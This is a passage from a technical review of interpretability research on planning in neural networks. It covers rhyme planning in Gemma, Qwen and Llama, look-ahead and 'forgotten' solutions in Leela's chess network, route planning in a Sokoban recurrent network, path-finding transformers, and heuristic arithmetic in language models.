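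The last test did not use a transcoder, so missing features can't explain its negative result. Jacopin paired poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, and copied the activations at the line break after that word from one poem to the other, in every layer. Gemma-2-2B then wrote the last line. The line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

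The activations at the two line breaks differed, so they contained some information about the line's last word. As in the large Qwen and Llama models, that information didn't affect the rhyme. The result covers only Gemma-2-2B, because Llama-3.2-1B rhymed too rarely on these poems to test.

### Why the results differ

Model size explains some of the pattern. On the "a" or "an" task, planning improved steadily from 4B to 14B within one family. Ma and Rui found that the line break had no effect in any Gemma-3 model below 27B, which agrees with Jacopin's result on Gemma-2-2B. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models develop it after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their error. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning, because a model that would have written "a" still receives the correct "an" from the training text before it has to predict "accountant",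 so the mistake doesn't hurt its later predictions. Reinforcement learning could encourage planning more, because the model works from its own output.

Size can't explain which models use the line break. Gemma-2-9B does, but Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, don't. The model family or its training data may matter more. Instruction tuning isn't the cause, because the base versions of Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B also respond to steering at the line break. Gemma treats a comma and a line break as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama treat them as one. Separate tokens aren't enough, though, because the small Gemma-3 models have them too and don't use the line break. Training models of the same size and design on different data, and testing them at several points during training, would show when and why the line break becomes a planning site.

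Results that depend on transcoders have further problems. The Haiku transcoder has 30 million features, while the ones Jacopin used have at most 2.5 million. The search method also matters. The Haiku researchers traced backwards from a finished line, whereas Jacopin searched for features whose directions point towards rhyming words, which favours features that make the model output a word immediately. On Qwen3-0.6B, replacing a single injected feature changed the increase in the word's probability over the baseline from 3.5 times to 33,860 times, but the probability was still only 0.009. Running both searches on one model with the same transcoder would show whether the model lacks a plan or the search failed to find one.

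Patching avoids these problems, and its results make improvisation the simplest explanation for Gemma-2-2B's couplets. The model may still plan in other tasks, since Nainani and colleagues found possible cases of planning in the code it writes. Improvisation is less certain for the larger Qwen and Llama models. A model that reads the rhyme from the last word of the first line could do so only at the end of the second line, or it could use the rhyme throughout that line.

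The missing experiment would combine existing methods to test whether a model adapts the earlier words of a line to its rhyme. Researchers would separately patch the activations at the line break and at the first line's last word between poems that differ in one word. They would let the model write the whole second line, then give only that line, without its ending, to an unsteered copy of the model. If the copy completes the patched line with the new rhyme more often than it does an unpatched line on the same topic, the patched model adapted the earlier words to that rhyme. Gemma-2-9B is a good model to start with because it uses the line break and is small enough for many repetitions.

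## Look-ahead inside a chess network

Jenner and colleagues used chess puzzles to look for planning in Leela's policy network. A puzzle has one winning move, and that move often wins only because of what the player does next, so researchers know in advance which future move a plan would have to contain. In verse, it is harder to say which earlier words a plan for a rhyme would require, because many different lines can lead to the same rhyme.

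### A network trained to predict the result of a search

For each legal move a in a position, the full engine's Monte Carlo tree search stores the policy network's probability P(a), the number of times N(a) it has explored the move, and the average value Q(a) of the positions it has reached that way. The value of a position is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which the network estimates with a second output called the value head. The engine repeatedly follows the move with the largest

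Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where N is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position and c grows slowly as the visits add up. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates highly and the engine has seldom tried. When the engine runs out of time, it plays the move it has visited most. This is search in the strict sense.

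Leela's developers trained the policy network to predict the visit counts that such searches produce. The network therefore has to approximate, in a single pass, the result the engine reaches after hundreds of evaluations. It could use heuristics that summarize what searches usually find, or it could do some look-ahead itself.

To find out which, Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone. It normally receives the earlier positions of the game along with the current one. They fine-tuned it to ignore the earlier positions so they wouldn't have to invent a plausible history for every board they altered. The fine-tuned network played as well as the original.

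### Puzzles that heuristics tend to miss

The dataset began as 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with the best continuation for both sides. A "move" here means one player's turn, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move would only lose a knight if White couldn't follow it with the rook move.

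Jenner and colleagues used a tiny chess network with 390,000 parameters as a stand-in for simple heuristics. They discarded every puzzle in which this network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, and in which the tiny network gave the opponent's reply a high probability, so that the line was forced. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The results therefore describe difficult tactical positions that Leela solves, most of them involving sacrifices, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position.

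Activation patching also needs an altered copy of each board. A program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece to an empty square. It kept those that lowered Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% while barely affecting the tiny network, then chose the one that affected the tiny network least. Each pair of boards therefore differs in a detail that a shallow heuristic would probably miss but that matters a few moves later.

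### The square where the later move lands

Leela scores a move from square i to square j by multiplying two vectors, one computed from the network's final state on square i and the other from its final state on square j. The final states on other squares don't directly affect the score. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares they involve.

They replaced the activations on one square at one layer with those from the altered board, and measured how far the log odds of the right move fell. (If p is the move's probability, its log odds are log(p/(1 − p)).) In the early layers, the square with the altered piece mattered most, because the two inputs differed only there. In the last layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most, because the network computes the move's score from it. In the layers between, the square where the third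 move lands became important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

For comparison, the largest effect among the 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55. This is a demanding comparison because it uses whichever other square mattered most. In the knight example, the activations on h4 strongly affect whether Leela plays a knight to g6, although the knight never goes to h4.

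The square of the opponent's reply didn't have a similar effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

### Passing information between moves

If the network uses the third move to choose the first, it has to carry information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn and found that head 12 in layer 12 had a much larger average effect than any other. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest entry is the one that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's.

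Setting this entry to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention entries, so removing one seldom matters. In most puzzles, though, removing even this one had an effect smaller than 1.5, so the network either has other routes or doesn't always need the information.

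Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move in a puzzle was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. They kept the connection to the rook's starting square, so the network could still represent the move but not what the rook would attack from its new position. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

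Finally, they trained a probe modelled on the head in layer 12. It takes the activation h on the first move's target square t₁ and compares it with the activation on every square y:

Pr(third move lands on y) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c).

U, V and c are learned, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square in 92% of held-out puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The 92% depends partly on the choice of puzzles, since nobody could predict the third move this well if the opponent had several good replies. The control shows that the probe can't find the move from the layout of the pieces alone, at least not after a random network has transformed it. The patching and ablation results show that Leela also uses the information.

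Together, these experiments show planning as defined here. On many hard puzzles, Leela represents a specific later move, and that representation affects which move it plays now. Jenner and colleagues did not find the exact algorithm. Leela might represent the board as it would stand after two moves, or it might only associate a certain later move with a certain first one. They also did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which search would require. Researchers have since described more of the planning mechanism in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game.

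### Longer lines

Cruz extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, adding about 2,200 puzzles for the seventh. The probe's accuracy fell with each later move by the player. For the seventh move, the probe was only slightly more accurate than on a random network, and patching that move's square had a small effect. The network's limit seems to be close to seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent.

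Cruz also sorted the puzzles by where the first three moves land, numbering each new square in order. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, and the third lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares differ, and in a 122 puzzle, the player's second move lands where the opponent has just moved. Head 12 in layer 12 matters most in 112 puzzles, while no single head matters much in 122 or 123 puzzles, so the best-understood part of the mechanism mainly handles sacrifices. Head 12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and head 17 in the same layer matters more when it doesn't.

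The same distinction appears later in the line. Patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent has just made a second capture, and almost none in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. Similarly, patching the third move's square has the largest effect in 112 puzzles and the smallest in 122 puzzles, and the seventh move roughly follows the same pattern. The network therefore seems to apply one mechanism to the same kind of exchange, whether it comes now or two turns later. The pattern has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, for example, the head in layer 12 mostly carries information from the third move instead of the predicted fifth.

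This reuse is evidence against the idea that Leela has memorized separate combinations for each length of line, since we wouldn't expect separate memories to share a mechanism. But Leela could still be using a more flexible kind of pattern matching, in which it recognizes a familiar exchange and retrieves the move that usually follows. Cruz says the experiments can't show whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

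### Two lines at once

To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave a probability of at least 30% to each of two first moves, A and B, that led to different third moves. Leela also had to give a high probability to one continuation of each line. The four squares where the player's pieces landed had to be different, neither line could end in checkmate, and both first moves had to be worse on the altered board. Of more than four million puzzles, 609 met these criteria.

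Patching the square of line B's first move consistently made Leela more likely to play line A, and vice versa. Patching the square of line B's third move also often made Leela more likely to play line A's first move. Head 12 in layer 12 moved information from the third move to the first within each line, with little sign that it moved information between the lines. Cruz concludes that the network considers multiple move sequences.

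There is good evidence that Leela represents two lines at once and that the later move in each one affects the choice. It is less clear that anything compares them. The move probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. Suppose Leela gives A and B 45% each and all other moves 10% together. If damaging line B lowers its score by 1, B's weight falls from 0.45 to about 0.17, and rescaling raises A to 63%, even though A's own score is unchanged. Two separate processes, each looking ahead along its own line, would therefore produce Cruz's result without any comparison between the lines.

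Choosing the higher score would be a small search over two options if each score reflected how well its line turns out, but not if it reflected how familiar the pattern is. Cruz's experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. One test would be to change what line B wins, say from a queen to a pawn, while keeping its moves on the same squares, and check whether B's score changes with the size of the gain. The samples are also small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles in each of the four groups that Cruz reports in detail, and in half to two thirds of the puzzles Leela wasn't really balanced between the two moves.

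In one position Cruz composed by hand, two first moves each led to checkmate on the player's next turn. Leela played neither, but head 12 in layer 12 still attended mainly to the squares of those two lines, though weakly. The look-ahead mechanism can therefore respond to a line the network doesn't play.

### Solutions that the network finds and drops

This happens often, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026. They adapted the logit lens to Leela by setting the outputs of all layers after a given one to zero and computing a full set of move probabilities from what remained. They avoided versions of the lens that need training, because those learn to reproduce the network's final answer and would hide any difference between that answer and the results at earlier layers.

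The network's preferred moves get stronger through its layers, which are numbered 0 to 14. In a tournament between the layers, each playing its highest-scoring move, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 after layer 5. It then rose slowly to 1117 at layer 11, and more steeply to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 at the final output. The steep rise begins at about the layers where Jenner and colleagues found information passing from the third move's square to the first move's square.

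In some puzzles, though, the right move ranks first at a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles. Using filters close to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, alongside 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves. They also required Leela to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the right first move had been played. So in every forgotten puzzle, Leela can follow the winning line after someone else starts it.

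In one example, Black wins by sacrificing a rook on g4. The network gives the sacrifice a probability of 88% at layer 10 and 61% at layer 13, but only 12% in its final output, where two moves that keep the rook and leave the game about level are more likely. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

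On these boards, Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three of the analyses by Jenner and colleagues, with similar results:

| | Puzzles Leela solves | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the third move's square | Much larger effect than other squares | Same pattern, somewhat smaller effect |
| Removing the single attention entry in layer 12 | Log odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Log odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
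| Probe for the third move, best accuracy | 90% | 79% |

The effects are smaller partly because the right move starts with a lower probability, which has less room to fall. The mechanism evidently runs, and Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network computes the correct solution but doesn't use it.

For some puzzles, that conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a middle layer could also rank the right move first just by favouring aggressive moves. The early and middle layers tend to do this, and the first move of the solution is a check in 76.9% of the forgotten puzzles and a capture in 77.9%. In the g4 example, the sacrifice already ranks first at layer 4, long before the layers where look-ahead has its largest effects.

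Sandmann and colleagues estimated how often the right move depends on look-ahead. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. When they removed the attention entry in layer 12, the right move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed the head's other 4,095 entries. Removing a similar entry in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a matched control. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds, since the information may travel by other routes. Look-ahead therefore contributed to a large share of the forgotten solutions, but the experiments don't show that it produced most of them.

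### A preference for safe play

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the final layer's attention step, so its drop in rank comes mostly from the last MLP. Because the replacement moves were so often quiet, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves.

They measured it with Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a classical chess engine that evaluates positions with formulas written by people. Its formulas include separate scores for the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. If c(s) is one of these scores for position s, and a layer gives move m the probability π(m), then the layer's preference for c is

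Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(s)],

which is the change in c that the layer's choices would produce on average. On 10,000 positions from ordinary games between engines, the early and middle layers leaned towards moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues steered against it. They computed the direction in the activations that most increases how strongly the final output favors reducing the opponent's threats. At layer 13, they subtracted a vector in that direction from the activations on every square, with a length half the average activation length. They chose this setting on 10,000 general puzzles, where it raised the share that Leela solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained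 and 129 lost. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that they had not used to choose it. Random directions helped much less.

The steering result doesn't mean that look-ahead had already solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On the general puzzles, the same steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier answer to recover. The published rates imply that such puzzles made up close to half of the 519 gains. Puzzles reward sacrifices and checks, so making a network bolder should help with them whether or not it has already found the answer.

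Two further results support the idea of an override. First, Sandmann and colleagues measured how strongly each of Stockfish's scores distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Three of the four safety-related scores steered the network better than this could explain, so the effect is more than a preference for certain types of move. Second, they steered at layer 2 and tracked the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered. The probability of the right move stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain came in the last layer. Steering seems more likely to have stopped the last layer from removing an existing solution than to have created a new one, which should have produced the gain earlier.

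### Whether the last layer makes a mistake

Leela was trained to match the outcome of a search. If that search also favored the quiet move, the last layer would be doing what it was trained to do. Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on every forgotten puzzle, and on average it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move. In 77.5% of these puzzles, layer 13 was closer to the search's result than the final output was.

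The last layer helps on the puzzles that Leela solves, since layer 13 alone would play the right move in only 76.7% of them. A preference for safety is presumably useful in most games, where a sacrifice usually loses a piece, but the last layer applies it even in the rare positions where it is wrong. The steered network's better results on puzzles don't show that it would play better in ordinary games.

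In the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the player an average winning probability of 21.6%, with a draw the most likely result, compared with 63.0% in the solved puzzles. Its estimate for the forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6% once the right first move is played. So although a middle layer ranks the winning move first, the network's estimate before that move is played doesn't reflect a win. Sandmann and colleagues' explanation is that the value head learned to predict the results of games played in Leela's own style. Averaging its estimates over the moves the network would play gives 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. Still, "the network has found the win" can only mean that the winning move ranked first at some layer, and perhaps that look-ahead helped to put it there.

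The table shows what search adds to the network's look-ahead. It gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the full engine plays the right move, for each limit on the number of positions it may evaluate. In the second row, the engine guides its search with the move probabilities from layer 13 instead of those from the last layer.

| Positions evaluated | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
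| Guided by the final output | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Guided by layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

With a single evaluation, the engine plays the network's top move, so it fails on every forgotten puzzle by definition. It solves more than half of them with eight evaluations. The search succeeds because it tries the sacrifice, evaluates the resulting position, and changes its choice if that position is good. The network has no such step after its last layer, so nothing corrects a preference that lowers the right move's ranking.

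Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too, but they ran the causal tests on only one, and they don't know how it implements the preference for safety. There is strong evidence that represented future moves influence that network's choice of move, but at best suggestive evidence that it compares lines by their outcomes. The look-ahead also doesn't always decide the output, which matters for whether the network as a whole can be said to plan.

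## Planning in networks trained on Sokoban and path-finding

Leela's policy network makes one pass through its layers for each move, so it can't return to a position it has misjudged. Some other game-playing networks keep an internal state from one step to the next, so they can continue processing the same position. The most thoroughly studied of these networks plays Sokoban.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes around a small walled board until every box stands on a target. The character can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The usual research version has 8 by 8 playable squares, four boxes and four targets. A first push may turn out to be right or wrong only because of something that happens 30 moves later. A program can generate so many levels that memorizing solutions is little help.

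### Better play with more time

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan in Sokoban without a built-in planner. They used model-free reinforcement learning, so the network learned from reward alone and never received a model of the game. "Model-free" describes only the training, so a large network might still learn to compute the outcomes of moves in its activations if that earns more reward.

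Their network, called DRC, is recurrent, so it carries its internal state from step to step. The state is a stack of grids laid out like the board, and each square's values depend on those of the neighbouring squares. The network has three layers and runs them three times, called ticks, before each move.

Guez and colleagues looked for signs of planning in DRC's behaviour, such as success on unfamiliar levels, and didn't examine its internal workings. DRC solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, while networks with built-in planning machinery solved at most 84%. DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

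They also tested whether the network played better with more time by making the character stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, so the network received no new information, but it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid layout, didn't improve.

A stored heuristic that gives its answer at once can't easily explain this result. But a heuristic could need several rounds to settle, for example if it combines information from distant parts of the board. The benefit of extra time therefore suggests some kind of repeated computation, but doesn't show that the network represents future moves.

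### Finding a plan and changing it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for those moves inside a network of the same design. The paper defines a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They began with probes for two properties of each square, the direction from which the character will next step onto the square and the direction in which the character will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. A probe read only one layer's 32 activations for one square, so it had 160 parameters. These probes did far better than similar ones that read the board itself, which makes it unlikely that the probes computed the moves themselves. The work on response planning in language models lacked this kind of control.

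Bush and colleagues then tracked how the plan formed by decoding it for the whole board at successive ticks. The decoded arrows formed several routes at once, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the first route looked promising but led nowhere, and a longer one replaced it. When the character had to stand still for five steps, the decoded plan became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. Bush and colleagues conclude that the process strongly resembles parallel bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem towards the middle. They call this part of their evidence qualitative.

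Finally, they edited the network's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on squares along the short route, and its vector for a movement direction to the activation at the start of the long route. Doing this in the third layer made the character walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

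This intervention works like a detour test. The researchers blocked the usual route in the network's internal representation and supplied only the start of an alternative, and the network completed the level by the new route. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also changed.

Bush and colleagues also saved copies of the network during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans were easier to decode gained more from five extra steps of standing still. This correlation supports the idea that the extra time improves these plans, but many abilities develop together early in training, so the interventions are stronger evidence.

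### Walking in loops to gain time

The network sometimes walks the character in a loop without touching a box, even though training gives it a small penalty for each step. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that most of these loops give the network time to improve its plan (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024).

Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level. Making the character stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early loops. When the researchers replaced each loop with an equal number of steps standing still, the character followed its original path afterward for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The decoded plan was worse than usual when a loop began, and it improved about 60% faster during loops than at comparable times outside them.

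Extra time also keeps the network from placing its first box too early. On levels that it solved only with six extra steps, its usual play put that box on a target about four steps too soon. This fits the view that the network acts on an incomplete plan when it has too little time.

Bush and colleagues had tested the plan's influence on specially built levels, so Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on hard levels as well. A probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When the researchers changed the direction the probe read on a box's square, the character's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases. The rate was 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Many of the failed changes would have left a box stuck.

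When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan. It may have recomputed the plan, but the intervention had changed only one square, so the rest of the old plan was probably still there.

### How the network stores and builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights and inspected all 96 channels in its hidden state. A channel is a grid of activations with one value for each square of the board. They found that 59 channels store planned moves, and called these path channels. For example, a high value on a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Researchers can therefore read the plan directly, without training a probe.

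To test this, they erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the share by 41.3%.

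Some path channels store moves due within about ten steps, and others store moves up to about 50 steps away. The network needs both kinds when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term channel after the first box has passed.

The network builds a plan with convolutional kernels, small sets of weights that it applies at every square. Some use the board input to start a route at each box and each target. Others, called plan extension kernels, lengthen these routes one square at a time. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and the target is square 7. The box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 6. If the "push right" channel is first active on squares 1 and 6, one round of extension adds squares 2 and 5, and a second adds squares 3 and 4, which completes the route.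 Extending only from the box would take five rounds. Separate, weaker kernels add turns, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.

The same kernels remove bad routes. A wall produces a negative value in the path channels, and the kernels spread it back along the route, just as they spread positive values. This weakens the route's last few steps until another direction can take over. In one large level, the network dropped a route that ran into a wall and found another. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network kept a plan that went through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values also have other uses in the short-term channels.

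Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square. In a level with two equally good routes, the slightly stronger one soon switched off the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active.

This account also led to a successful prediction about larger boards. The network's original output stage fits only one board size. With that stage replaced, the network could solve zig-zag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares, but its plans faded before longer routes were complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25. Larger factors sometimes made the plan chaotic.

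### Whether the network searches

Taufeeque and colleagues reached different conclusions about search in their two studies. In 2024, they concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no representation of each plan's value, and the benefit from extra time didn't track the number of positions that a standard search algorithm would explore. In 2025, they found competing routes and a mechanism that selects between them. They called the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that is itself an optimizer.

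The case for search is stronger here than in chess, where two lines of moves may have differed only in how familiar they were to the network. In the Sokoban network, the representation of a route strengthens as the route extends towards a target and weakens when it runs into a wall, so its strength depends partly on whether the route works.

But a working route's strength doesn't measure how good the route is. The researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each ending two squares from the target. The network chose the longer one, although the training reward favours fewer steps. When the long route ended three squares from the target and the short route two, the network chose the short one. The network usually takes short routes because they connect first, so the selection resembles a race more than a comparison of calculated values.

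Under the search criterion, the competing routes are clearly options, and the kernels evaluate them. Whether the network explicitly represents an objective is less clear, because its preference for short routes is only a consequence of how the kernels work. The network meets the criterion if "connect this box to a target" counts as the objective, but not if the objective must also include route length.

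The explanation is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. When they predicted each channel's activations from its described meaning, the predictions correlated with the real values at about 0.66 for box channels and 0.51 for character channels, though they consider these lower bounds. They can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the character one square sometimes changes the plan. They studied one network in detail and used an automatic method on four others they had trained separately. All four had plan extension kernels, and most showed the same suppression between directions.

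### Transformers that find paths

The Sokoban network's layout matches the board, which makes its plans unusually easy to see, but transformers have no such built-in layout. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a small transformer, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, trained to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's connections in random order, then gives a goal and the root, and the model has to write the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

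The model works backward from the goal. Suppose the connections are 1→2, 1→3, 2→4 and 2→5, the root is 1 and the goal is 5. The first layer attaches each parent to its child. The second layer looks up the parent of 5 and finds 2. The third looks up the parent of 2 and finds 1, which is the root, so the first step from the root must be to 2. Each layer after the first climbs one level, so the model can cover five levels.

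Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing a layer's attention output with the output from a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the layer passes on only that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five steps, the model kept close to 100% of its performance.

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions whose content it no longer uses, such as commas, and joins them at the end. Replacing the activations at these positions had no effect on paths of up to four steps and a large effect on paths longer than five. The last two layers also apply a simple heuristic that favours children of the current node that aren't dead ends. The model therefore plans when the goal is close enough and otherwise relies partly on this heuristic.

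Backward chaining in a tree is planning, because the goal determines the present step, but it doesn't require search. Each node has one parent, so working back from the goal involves no choice, whereas working forward does because a node can have several children. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same task in a one-layer transformer, which writes out the path from goal to root and then reverses it. This transformer uses extra text where Brinkmann and colleagues' model uses extra layers, so its plan is in its output.

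A path through a general network of one-way links does involve choices, because a point can have several links in and several out. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next point on a path from a start to a goal. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a model trained on these did badly when it had to look further ahead. A model trained on graphs designed to defeat shortcuts, with an even spread of distances, was almost perfect on all the test sets. When the training distances stopped at 12 steps, the model also succeeded at 13 and 14 steps, but not beyond.

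Saparov and colleagues traced the method the models had learned. For every point in parallel, the model keeps a set of the points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 from 3, the next layer records that 5 is reachable from 1. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer. These sets are a little like the successor representation, but the model computes them afresh from each prompt. To choose a step, it only has to find which next point has the goal in its set, which comes close to a search among options.

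Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't help. Letting the model write intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but the model still struggled as graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues conclude that larger transformers won't learn robust search through standard training. That is a long extrapolation from small models trained from scratch, and it leaves open what a large model can learn through reinforcement learning.

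The difficulty also depends on the kind of graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) tested only whether models could tell if two points are connected. On grids, accuracy approached 100% as the graphs grew, partly because larger grids supply more training pairs. On graphs made of separate chains, the models didn't get enough examples to learn the task. The models learned to solve the grid task using the difference between the two points' representations, which may not require tracing a path. Success on a path-finding task is therefore weak evidence of planning until researchers have found the method the model uses.

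### Compared with the rhyme evidence

These studies are stronger evidence of planning than the rhyme experiments, partly because the tasks have known solutions. In Sokoban or path-finding on a tree, researchers can work out which earlier steps a route to the target requires and check whether the network takes them, as they can with a chess puzzle.

The evidence from Sokoban also covers more of the mechanism than the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Sokoban account describes kernels that the network applies to every square of every level and explains how a plan starts, grows and fails, whereas the detailed account of Haiku's planning covers a single couplet.

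Several differences make it uncertain whether language models plan in the same way. The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million parameters and trained on two billion steps of one puzzle in which planning helps. It chooses among four directions, and its state has a built-in map on which it can represent a route. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens and learns mostly by predicting text, where planning may seldom help enough to justify the computation. The path-finding models are transformers, but those that Saparov and colleagues trained can attend to later positions, which language models can't. Brinkmann and colleagues gave their model separate tokens for the two ends of each connection, and they say it is unclear whether large language models solve such tasks in a similar way.

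The limit on depth is more likely to carry over to language models, because every transformer computes each token with a fixed number of layers. A language model that needs more steps than its layers allow has to write some of them down, work on several parts in parallel, or fall back on a rule of thumb.

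## Tasks solved by many heuristics instead of one procedure

Adding two numbers has a short, exact procedure: add the ones, carry if necessary, then add the tens. Several language models seem to combine many narrow rules instead of following this procedure or memorizing answers, and no single rule gives the answer. If models solve even addition this way, the mechanisms that look like planning might be larger collections of such rules.

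### Arithmetic in language models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four open models, including Llama3-8B, do arithmetic, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =" that the model answered correctly. The researchers patched each attention head and MLP with its activation from a different problem and measured how the answer's probability changed. They found that a few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by how high the right answer scored relative to the top token.

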